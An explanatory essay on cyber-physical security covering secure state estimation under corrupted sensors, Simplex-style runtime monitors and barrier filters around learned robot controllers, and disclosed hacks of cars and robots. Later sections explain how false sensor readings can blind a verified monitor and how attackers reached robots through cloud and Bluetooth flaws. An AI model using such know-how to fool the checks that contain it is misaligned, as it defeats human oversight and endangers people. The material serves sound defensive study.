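Few machines have five copies of every sensor. A robotaxi measures its speed one way and its position another, and the laws of motion connect the two. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far those connections can replace copies. They describe the machine by its state *x*, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and write

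*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *y* is the list of readings. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for every sensor they don't control and can take any value for the others. The machine's own commands don't appear because the software has access to them and can subtract their effect.

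A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. As stated in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013), the theorem is that software can recover the state despite any *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed. If a machine fails this condition, there are attacks that no software can correct.

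What a robot's sensors measure can matter much more than how many there are. For a delivery robot on a straight path, one position sensor is enough to work out the whole state, because two readings in a row also give the speed. Speed sensors alone can never give the position. A robot with two position sensors and ten speed sensors therefore fails the condition even for *q* = 1, because removing both position sensors makes the position unobservable. If an attacker corrupts one of the position sensors, one might read 100 metres and the other 130, with both readings advancing at the same rate. The ten speed readings are consistent with both, so they can't be used to identify the corrupted one. A third position sensor would make that possible, and a robot with three position sensors and no speed sensors would meet the condition for *q* = 1.

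The factor is two because two explanations of the same readings can assume that different sensors are false. In the robot example, the robot may be at 100 metres with a false second sensor, or at 130 metres with a false first sensor. Only a sensor that both explanations treat as correct can show which is right. In general, each explanation can treat *q* sensors as false, so up to 2*q* sensors may be no use for telling the two apart. If the remaining sensors determine the state by themselves, two different states can't both fit the readings. No method can determine the state once half the sensors are corrupted, because removing twice that number leaves none.

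Software needs fewer uncompromised sensors to detect an attack than to correct for it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the example of a system with seven sensors, in which an attacker must control five to stay undetected but only three to prevent the software from working out the true state. If the attacker controls three or four, the software can therefore detect the attack but not correct for it. Detection alone may be enough for the delivery robot, which can stop and wait for help, but it is less useful for a drone in flight.

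A better controller doesn't get around the limit, because Fawzi and colleagues showed that if some controller can keep the machine stable despite the corrupted sensors, the state can also be estimated despite them. The most important assumption is that the attacker controls at most *q* sensors, which a designer can't confirm from the mathematics. The other assumptions are easier to relax. The original theorem is about linear systems with perfect sensors, but *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits Pajic and colleagues with extending the guarantee to noise and errors in the model. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) generalizes the idea of observability after sensor removal to nonlinear systems.

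### Finding the corrupted sensors

Even when the readings determine the state, the software still has to find it. The obvious method is to assume that one group of *q* sensors is corrupted, check whether the others all fit a single state, and try the next group if they don't. With five sensors, two of them corrupted, there are only 10 possible groups. The 23 cameras, lidars and radars on Waymo's newest car would give 33,649 groups if five were corrupted, and a machine with 60 sensors, ten of them corrupted, would give about 75 billion.

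Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that the general problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly, and nobody has found one. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the solution to a set of equations that has the fewest non-zero numbers. They show how to turn any such problem into one about corrupted sensors, where the non-zero numbers represent the attacker's changes. Checking in advance whether a design satisfies the 2*q* condition is also hard in general, because there are so many groups of sensors whose removal must be checked.

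This gives some support to people who think complexity is the problem, because each added sensor adds groups to search. But the search is hard in the worst case, which designers can often avoid. Mao and colleagues split the machine's motion into separate patterns, such as a steady drift or a swing that dies away. If at least 2*q* + 1 sensors can observe each pattern, the software can recover the patterns one at a time, and the computation grows slowly. For a large class of systems, this condition is the same as the theorem's. A machine with half a dozen sensors can simply try every group.

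### What independence is worth

Suppose an attack has a probability of 0.1 of fooling any one sensor, and that the sensors are independent, so fooling one makes it no more likely that another is fooled too. A machine that follows the majority of five sensors goes wrong only if the attack fools at least three. The probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single sensor. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three sensors and four sensors out of five.

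If a shared cause also makes all five sensors wrong at once with probability 0.05, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent, and most of the benefit is lost. Adding more sensors hardly helps. With nine, the independent part falls to about 0.09 per cent, but the total is still 5.1 per cent, because no number of sensors can bring it below 5 per cent. Reducing the probability of the shared cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the five-sensor total to 1.8 per cent. Five sensors are still better than one, which would be wrong 14.5 per cent of the time under the same conditions.

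These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate when there is an attacker. Someone who has found a signal that fools one camera can probably use it to fool another of the same model, so thirteen identical cameras might give little more protection than one. Supporters therefore insist on sensors that use different physical principles, not just more copies of the same sensor.

Sensors that work on different principles can still fail for the same reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar may both miss because the software for each has trouble telling still objects from the background. It concludes that using different kinds of sensor reduces such shared causes but can't entirely remove them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes errors that happen before the sensor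 data is fused, such as frozen or delayed camera frames. It also describes calibration errors, in which the software has the wrong position or angle for a sensor. Every sensor may then appear to work normally while the car places the same pedestrian in two locations.

### Two aircraft accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS, which was supposed to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, pushed it down repeatedly. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and didn't compare it with the other. Before the second crash, the reading from the sensor in use jumped to about 75 degrees while the other sensor read about 15.

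Two sensors aren't enough to correct a false reading, because the theorem requires at least one sensor to remain after two are removed. But two are enough to detect a false reading, and that would have sufficed here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This change added one input and one rule, which made the system slightly more complex but almost certainly safer.

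Designers can look for this kind of dependence before an accident. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021) describe a method for doing so in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* and test it on three cases, including MCAS. They model the machine twice, once with a sensed value that always equals the real one and once with a sensed value that can be anything. They then try to prove that the difference can't affect whether the machine stays safe.

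The computers on Air France flight 447 compared readings from several sensors, which MCAS did not do. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, measured its airspeed with three probes of the same type. Ice crystals blocked several of them at nearly the same time, a common-mode failure. The computers detected the inconsistent speeds and disconnected the autopilot. The readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew had pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

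A fourth probe of the same kind would probably have iced up too. A measurement that didn't rely on air pressure in a tube would have been more useful, and the crew had one. The standard procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known combination of pitch angle and engine thrust, neither of which depends on the probes. The machine detected the fault correctly, but its safety then depended on the pilots' response, and they didn't apply the procedure.

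### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Independent versions of a program might seem easier to make than independent probes, because software can't ice up. Engineers had hoped so since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and the machine follows the majority result. The Swedish railways around Gothenburg used a simpler form with two programs, and turned the signals red if the results differed.

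*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

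Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from the habits of one classroom.

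Knight and Leveson studied programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than expected from programs that fail independently, but not that it is useless. They thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not prevent many of the shared failures.

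Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They generated 69 programs with 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. In 429 of a million cases, at least two of these 48 failed together, when about 115 such cases were expected. Changing the language made almost no difference. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 shared failures within each language, so nearly all of them must have been on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had doubted that the specification caused the failures in their own experiment.

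Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and 11,844 of them never failed. The average number of failures in a million cases fell by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

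## The view that a small trusted part can contain the rest

A majority vote only helps if most of the programs are right. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed an arrangement in which only one program has to be right, and it can be simple enough for engineers to verify. A more complicated program controls the machine most of the time, but it doesn't have to be verified. If this works, engineers don't have to check a whole robotaxi or humanoid robot, which would be too complex.

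*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a much faster one. They run the fast program with a time limit and let it rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

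### A simple controller in reserve

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no test for whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask for less. A command is acceptable if, after carrying it out, the machine would still be in a state that a simple controller could handle. His design, called Simplex, repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
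2. The simple controller works out a command of its own, such as full braking.
3. A monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would lead and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, a switch sends the complex controller's command to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the simple controller's.

The states that pass the check make up the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

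The proof of safety assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, either the complex controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the simple controller takes over from the current state, which is also recoverable. The machine therefore always stays in a recoverable state, however badly the complex controller behaves.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older, well-understood control rules of the 747. The first is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle. The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years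 earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. This is its only manoeuvre on the F-16, and engineers could check it in advance.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This directly answers people who think complexity is the weakness, at least when it is in the software.

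A complex body, however, makes the recoverable set harder to compute, because the set depends on how the machine moves. The state of a car heading for a wall consists of two numbers, its distance from the wall and its speed. If a computer tries 100 values of each, it has 10,000 combinations to check. A humanoid with 56 joints, like Atlas, has at least 112 numbers in its state, an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same method would produce at least 10²²⁴ combinations. Yang, Islam and colleagues avoid checking every combination by using barrier certificates, functions that prove a whole region safe at once, but such functions are usually hard to find. Alternatively, the machine can simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre on board in every cycle. This requires only one predicted path at a time, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

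The simple controller also needs a safe state it can bring the machine to. A car can stop and an aeroplane can circle, but a robot in mid-stride has no equally simple manoeuvre.

### How late the brakes can wait

A Simplex switch can be abrupt, since the passengers feel nothing until the brakes go on at full strength. Control barrier functions make the correction gradual. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method with a safety margin *h*(*x*), a number calculated from the machine's state *x*. The machine is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is

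rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that always uses the full allowance gets ever closer to the limit without crossing it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking, or 400 / 12, which is about 33 metres. The safety margin is whatever remains of the gap *d*:

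*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is the speed and *b* the maximum braking. If the car accelerates at *u* (negative when it brakes), the gap shrinks at the rate *v* and the stopping distance grows at the rate *v* × *u* / *b*. Putting both into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *b* × (*α* × *h* / *v* − 1)

With *α* at 1 per second, the car may hold its speed when the gap is 53.3 metres. At 40 metres the margin is 6.7 metres, and the car has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. At 33.3 metres it has to brake at its maximum of 6. A larger *α* delays the braking, so at 3 per second the car could still hold its speed at 40 metres.

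A filter built on this condition changes the main controller's command only as much as the condition requires. If the planner commands braking of 5 at the 40-metre point, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but if the planner commands only 1, the filter raises it to 4. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. If a disturbance pushes the machine out, *h* becomes negative, and the condition then forces *h* to rise.

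The proof is about a model of the car, so it holds for the real car only if that car can brake at the assumed 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 4, the car would need 50 metres to stop, and a filter that still assumed 6 would let it get much too close.

### Keeping the trusted part out of reach

Sha's design requires the simple controller to run on time and to work despite the faults that its designers planned for. Faults in the complex software must also be unable to corrupt that controller. Many existing machines don't meet this last condition. In PX4, for example, the modules share one memory space, so an intruder who took over any module might be able to overwrite the monitor.

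The idea therefore also depends on isolation, and the best-known tool for this is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a minimal operating system core that controls which memory and devices each program can use. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by its developers, describes machine-checked proofs that the code behaves only as its specification allows. They also proved that a program can never gain more access than its assigned policy allows, or change data that the policy puts off limits. Another proof covers reading other programs' data, but not what a program might infer from the timing of events.

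The US defence research agency DARPA tried the approach on aircraft in a programme called HACMS. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the separate flight computer. They first ran the old software unchanged on top of seL4, which added no security. They then split it into isolated partitions, and finally rewrote the critical partitions as small programs. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition.

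In February 2017 the red team attacked again, this time with the helicopter in the air and, according to DARPA (2025), two test pilots on board. The attackers had all the code and documentation. The organisers also gave them full administrator rights in the camera partition, as if they had already broken in there. They still couldn't get out of that partition or disturb the flight. They could only send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. A virus on a USB stick, inserted during maintenance, didn't make the flight unsafe either.

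This is strong evidence, since the same helicopter had failed before the change and the attackers had more help than real attackers would. But the air-vehicle project cost 18 million US dollars over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The kernel already existed by then, and its developers had reported in 2009 that the original proof took about 20 person-years. They now say that others can build on this work for less than traditional testing costs.

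The team also proved only specific properties, not that the helicopter as a whole was secure. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher lists properties such as memory safety and protection against malformed messages. Jamming was out of scope. The method works for requirements that the separation between partitions can enforce, such as "the camera software can't send flight commands". A fake satellite signal doesn't break any such rule, because the receiver is supposed to pass positions to the flight software.

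Some processors have isolation built in. ARM's TrustZone divides a chip into a secure and a non-secure side, and code on the non-secure side can't read or change the secure memory. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses TrustZone to protect a check on an anti-lock braking controller. The controller stays on the non-secure side, where an attacker might alter its constants, its target or its output. The secure side receives the inputs first and uses a model of the brakes to calculate the range the output should fall in. If the output is outside that range, a recovery routine takes over. Longari and colleagues left the controller on the non-secure side because moving it would have made the trusted part larger and harder to verify. The check added little computing time, but it could take longer to catch smaller alterations. It also treats sensor readings that arrive over the car's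 network as trustworthy.

*FIRED* (2017) describes a defence that repeatedly restarts the controller, wiping out whatever an intruder has placed in its memory, without needing to detect the intrusion. It relies on the machine's inertia to carry it through each restart. A car's engine tolerated a restart every 125 milliseconds, and a quadcopter about one a second. Each restart also rearranges the software so that the same intrusion is less likely to work twice. Like seL4, this protects against attacks on software but not against false sensor readings, which would persist after a restart.

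### Recovering after a sensor attack

For a drone, switching to a simple controller often means landing, possibly somewhere dangerous or within the attacker's reach. Recovery methods try to keep the drone flying using the information that is still reliable.

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, built a system called DeLorean. After a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean uses the errors in each part of the state estimate to work out which sensors are under attack. It disconnects only those sensors and replaces their readings with estimates based on states it recorded before the attack. An earlier method disconnected every sensor. When the researchers attacked two of a drone's five sensors during take-off, the drone using the earlier method climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because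 it had no live measurement of height, and during a second attack it landed 15 metres from its target.

In attacks on several sensors at once, DeLorean identified 96 per cent of the attacked sensors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. It recovered the vehicle in 93 per cent of cases. The tests used four real and two simulated vehicles. They included no obstacles, and no vehicle was under attack at the start.

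A vehicle that avoids a crash may still break the limits of its mission. In another experiment, an attack on a drone's gyroscope made it dive, and an existing recovery method stopped the dive but left the drone flying at 15 metres on a mission with a minimum height of 25. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, therefore trained a recovery controller to respect limits on height and area as well. Under attacks on a single sensor, it recovered the vehicle in 92 per cent of cases and prevented violations of those limits in 87.5 per cent. It used up to 15 per cent more computing time on real vehicles. SpecGuard recovered about twice as many vehicles as the five earlier methods it was compared with, which included DeLorean. Since DeLorean had scored 93 per cent in its own tests, these rates probably depend a lot on the choice of attacks and on what counts as recovery.

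SpecGuard works best as a second controller that takes over when a detector raises an alarm, much like Simplex. Its recovery controller, however, is a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. It runs in a protected part of the computer, which makes it hard for an intruder to alter, but nobody has proved that it will do the right thing. A recovery rate of 92 per cent is useful to a drone operator, but Sha's argument holds only if the simple controller succeeds every time.

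### Monitors for learned robots

This approach is difficult to apply to vision-language-action models because a barrier function needs the position of each obstacle, which such a model doesn't supply. The models otherwise seem ideal for it, since nobody can verify them and a filter could correct the movements they output.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets the obstacle's position from additional models. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the object the robot is most likely to hit, such as a red milk carton. A second network finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply its distance. The software then fits one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the carton and another around the robot's gripper, and a barrier filter keeps the two apart. In simulation, this raised the obstacle avoidance rate by over 50 per cent, and the robot completed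 nearly 10 per cent more tasks. The proof that the gripper will not touch the obstacle holds only if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoid encloses it.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested more complicated conditions, in which the obstacle moved and either the gripper or the forearm could hit it. When the obstacle slid 150 millimetres, the robot hit it in 53 per cent of runs without a filter and 40 per cent with an adapted version of Hu and colleagues' filter. Agarwal's own filter, which puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle with a camera, reduced this to 25 per cent, but the robot completed 58 per cent of tasks instead of 65. Averaged over six kinds of test, Agarwal's filter reduced collisions from 66 to 27 per cent. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with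 the filter and 11 of 16 without.

That is a large improvement, but a collision in more than a quarter of runs isn't containment. Agarwal explains that the proof no longer applies because the obstacle's position is an estimate and the obstacle can move between updates. The design also has a gap. When no movement satisfies all the conditions, the program carries out the learned model's original command. In Simplex, the simple controller would take over at that point.

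Other groups have moved the safety check closer to the model it checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into the process that generates the movements, and reports that 83 per cent of runs had no collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates obstacles using the model's attention weights, which indicate the parts of an image it relies on. This saves computation, but if the model fails to detect a glass, the filter may well miss it too.

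Many recent monitors are themselves learned. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, train one network to recognise failures in camera images and another to predict whether a proposed action will lead to one. *WAtcher* (2026) generates a short video of each proposed action's effects and uses it to judge the action. On actions proposed by a robot's own model, the video raised the monitor's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, averaged over safe and unsafe actions. Replacing the generated video with a perfect simulation raised it only to 90 per cent, so some of the errors come from the judging rather than the prediction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses general-purpose models such as GPT-4o as monitors, and the robot sends them video over the internet.

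These monitors can detect failures that no simple formula describes, such as a robot folding the wrong shirt. But they are large networks that nobody has verified, so they can't be the small trusted part that Sha had in mind. They can also be too slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a collision may happen while a monitor is still diagnosing the problem.

### When the monitor's own sensors are wrong

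Even a fully verified monitor relies on a state estimate, which usually comes from the same sensors as the controller it checks. Suppose an attacker adds 10 metres to every distance that the car in the braking example measures. When the true gap is 30 metres, the monitor receives a reading of 40 metres and calculates a margin of 6.7 metres. The real margin is minus 3.3 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully at once. A Simplex switch that correctly followed a proven rule to brake at a reported gap of 33.3 metres would start braking at a true gap of 23.3 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 39 kilometres an hour.

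A false reading can also make the monitor cause an accident, much as wrong data from a single sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of the 737 MAX.

One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, for example a radar when the main controller relies on cameras. The designer then has to choose what the car does when the two disagree, and any rule for two sensors lets an attacker who fools one of them either stop the car or hide an obstacle. If the car always acts on the shorter distance, an attacker has to fool both sensors to cause a collision but only one to stop the car in traffic, and false alarms from the two sensors add up. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it makes fewer false stops, but an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling one sensor.

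Another remedy is to subtract the largest expected error from every reading. With a 10-metre allowance, the car at 20 metres per second needs a reported gap of 43.3 metres instead of 33.3. If the reported gap is 33.3 metres, it may travel at only 16.7 metres per second, or 60 kilometres an hour instead of 72. These limits apply on every trip, whether or not anyone attacks the car. The allowance also works only if the error stays within the designer's estimate. A data sheet can give a limit for accidental errors, but an attacker who makes an obstacle disappear from the data leaves no distance to subtract from.

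Both remedies make the monitor step in more often, but it can't do so much more often without causing too many unnecessary stops. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates a robot monitor by the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm and the average time it takes to catch a failure. A more sensitive setting catches failures sooner but raises alarms in more of the successful runs.

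The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms so seriously that they ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how long the system could wait, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

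The designers also worried about false inputs, since a faulty navigation unit might make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't act when it detects a failure in a system it depends on. This is a sensible precaution against accidental faults, but an attacker who could cause a detectable failure could also turn off Auto GCAS.

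## The view that ordinary security failures matter more

Many people who hold the fourth view break into products for a living. They point out that deceiving a monitor with false sensor readings takes equipment and skill that an intruder who can log in as the machine's operator doesn't need. They accept that a laser can spoof a lidar. But people who have taken over a car or robot remotely have usually come in through a missing password, an open wireless link or a cloud account, and a maker that worries about lasers may neglect these. In 2017 the security company IOActive tested robots and robot software from several manufacturers and found nearly 50 flaws, many of them in communications and login checks.

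### From a cable to a phone call

For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, plugged a laptop into a 2009 car's diagnostic port, the socket under the dashboard that mechanics use. They worked out the car's internal messages partly by sending random ones and watching what happened. They could then use the laptop to stop the engine or brake individual wheels, without deceiving any sensor. On a closed runway, at up to 40 miles per hour, they could also release the brakes in the same way, so that pressing the pedal did nothing.

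In 2011, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, from the same two universities, broke into the same model of car without touching it. This answered the objection that someone sitting in the car with a laptop could just as well cut the brake lines. They got in with a doctored music CD, through the diagnostic equipment that garages use, over Bluetooth, and by calling the car's built-in phone. Each route gave them complete control of the car's computers.

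The Jeep takeover of 2015 also began with a phone connection. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek found that the entertainment unit accepted commands, without a password, from other devices on the Sprint mobile network. Because the unit didn't require signed code, they could then get from it to the rest of the car. Sprint blocked the connection, and Fiat Chrysler carried out its recall without replacing any sensors or motors, by mailing owners a software update on USB sticks.

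### Three robots in 2026

The Chinese company Unitree makes the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot sold mainly for research and teaching. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access (full administrator rights) to the computer that controls its walking (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). An attacker could start one of them from within Bluetooth range.

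The Bluetooth attack depended on several failures in a row. The robot accepted setup messages from devices it had never paired with, and would send any of them a secret key in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. The key gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi settings, and a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software then let Laflamme run his own commands as administrator. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) notes that this kind of memory error is decades older than humanoid robots.

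Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and this stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it. The errors in the robot's software took longer to fix. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, though he tried this with only two robots in one room. He lists switching off collision detection among the things an intruder could do, which is worrying because the robot weighs about 90 pounds. Unitree had already been warned in September 2025, when Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup of several of its robots, including the G1. They said an attack using it could also spread from robot to robot,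 according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, had a simpler failure. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The most basic flaw lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi use its control pages without logging in. They can watch the cameras, steer the robot, trigger the emergency stop, and manage the satellite positioning and lidar. An intruder with this access has little reason to spoof the lidar. The other two flaws let an attacker join an operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. The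 attacker must first get onto the robot's Wi-Fi, which normally means being nearby. INCIBE reported no fix in July, and according to Modern Robotics & A.I. the advisory still listed none in early December.

Makris also investigated Yarbo's garden robots, which mow lawns and clear snow. In May 2026 he had his own mower run him over to show that he could control the robots over the internet, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Every robot had the same root password. If an owner changed it, the next firmware update changed it back, according to Information Age, which puts the number of exposed mowers at over 11,000. TechSpot adds that Makris could restart a robot even while its owner was using the emergency shutdown.

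The cloud service made the problem much larger. Yarbo's phone apps contained the same login details for every user, and anyone who extracted them could send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-10557*). The robots' data stream disclosed the serial numbers. Yarbo has since released updates, and Aviatrix gives 3.17.4 as the first safe version of the app. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) warns that even with the shared login removed, one stolen account could still reach the whole fleet unless the cloud service also checks which robots each account may command.

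Unitree's cloud service lacked the same check. Authentication establishes who is sending a command, while authorisation establishes whether that sender may command this particular robot. Both companies required some kind of valid login but let it work on other people's machines. SharkNinja's cloud service had the same flaw. Until the company fixed it in July, anyone with a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could control others in the same region.

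Scale is probably the best reason to worry about ordinary security flaws more than about laser attacks on sensors. Suppose, with invented figures, that either kind of attack costs $50,000 to develop, and that a sensor attack costs another $100 per machine because someone has to go to each one. Attacking 11,000 robots would cost $50,000 through the cloud and $1.15 million through the sensors. For a single robot, the costs would be almost the same. The argument is therefore strong when criminals want to hold a whole fleet to ransom, but much weaker when someone wants to stop one particular car.

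### What a count of known flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a first analysis of data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79 per cent) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

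The database has 255 records specific to robots. If these are part of the 1,134, the 79 per cent figure mostly describes drones and AI software. The figures for robots alone still support the fourth view, because an attacker could use 167 of the 255 flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. The analysts found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have undocumented fixes. The analysts also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but they stress that this is their own assessment, which nobody has proved with attacks.

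The records also can't show how often attackers use the flaws. Most of them come from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the announcement of an earlier database, notes that the list leaves out risk, impact and fixes. A count of records also gives every flaw the same weight, so Yarbo's shared login counts as much as a flaw in a laboratory arm that few people own.

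Sensor weaknesses are likely to be missing from vulnerability databases. A record normally names a product and the versions affected, and the maker closes it by releasing a new version. This works for a missing password but not for a camera that a bright light can blind, because every camera has that weakness and no update removes it. If robots had 100 network flaws and 100 sensor weaknesses, and researchers registered 80 of the network flaws but only 2 of the sensor weaknesses, about 98 per cent of the database's records would be about networks.

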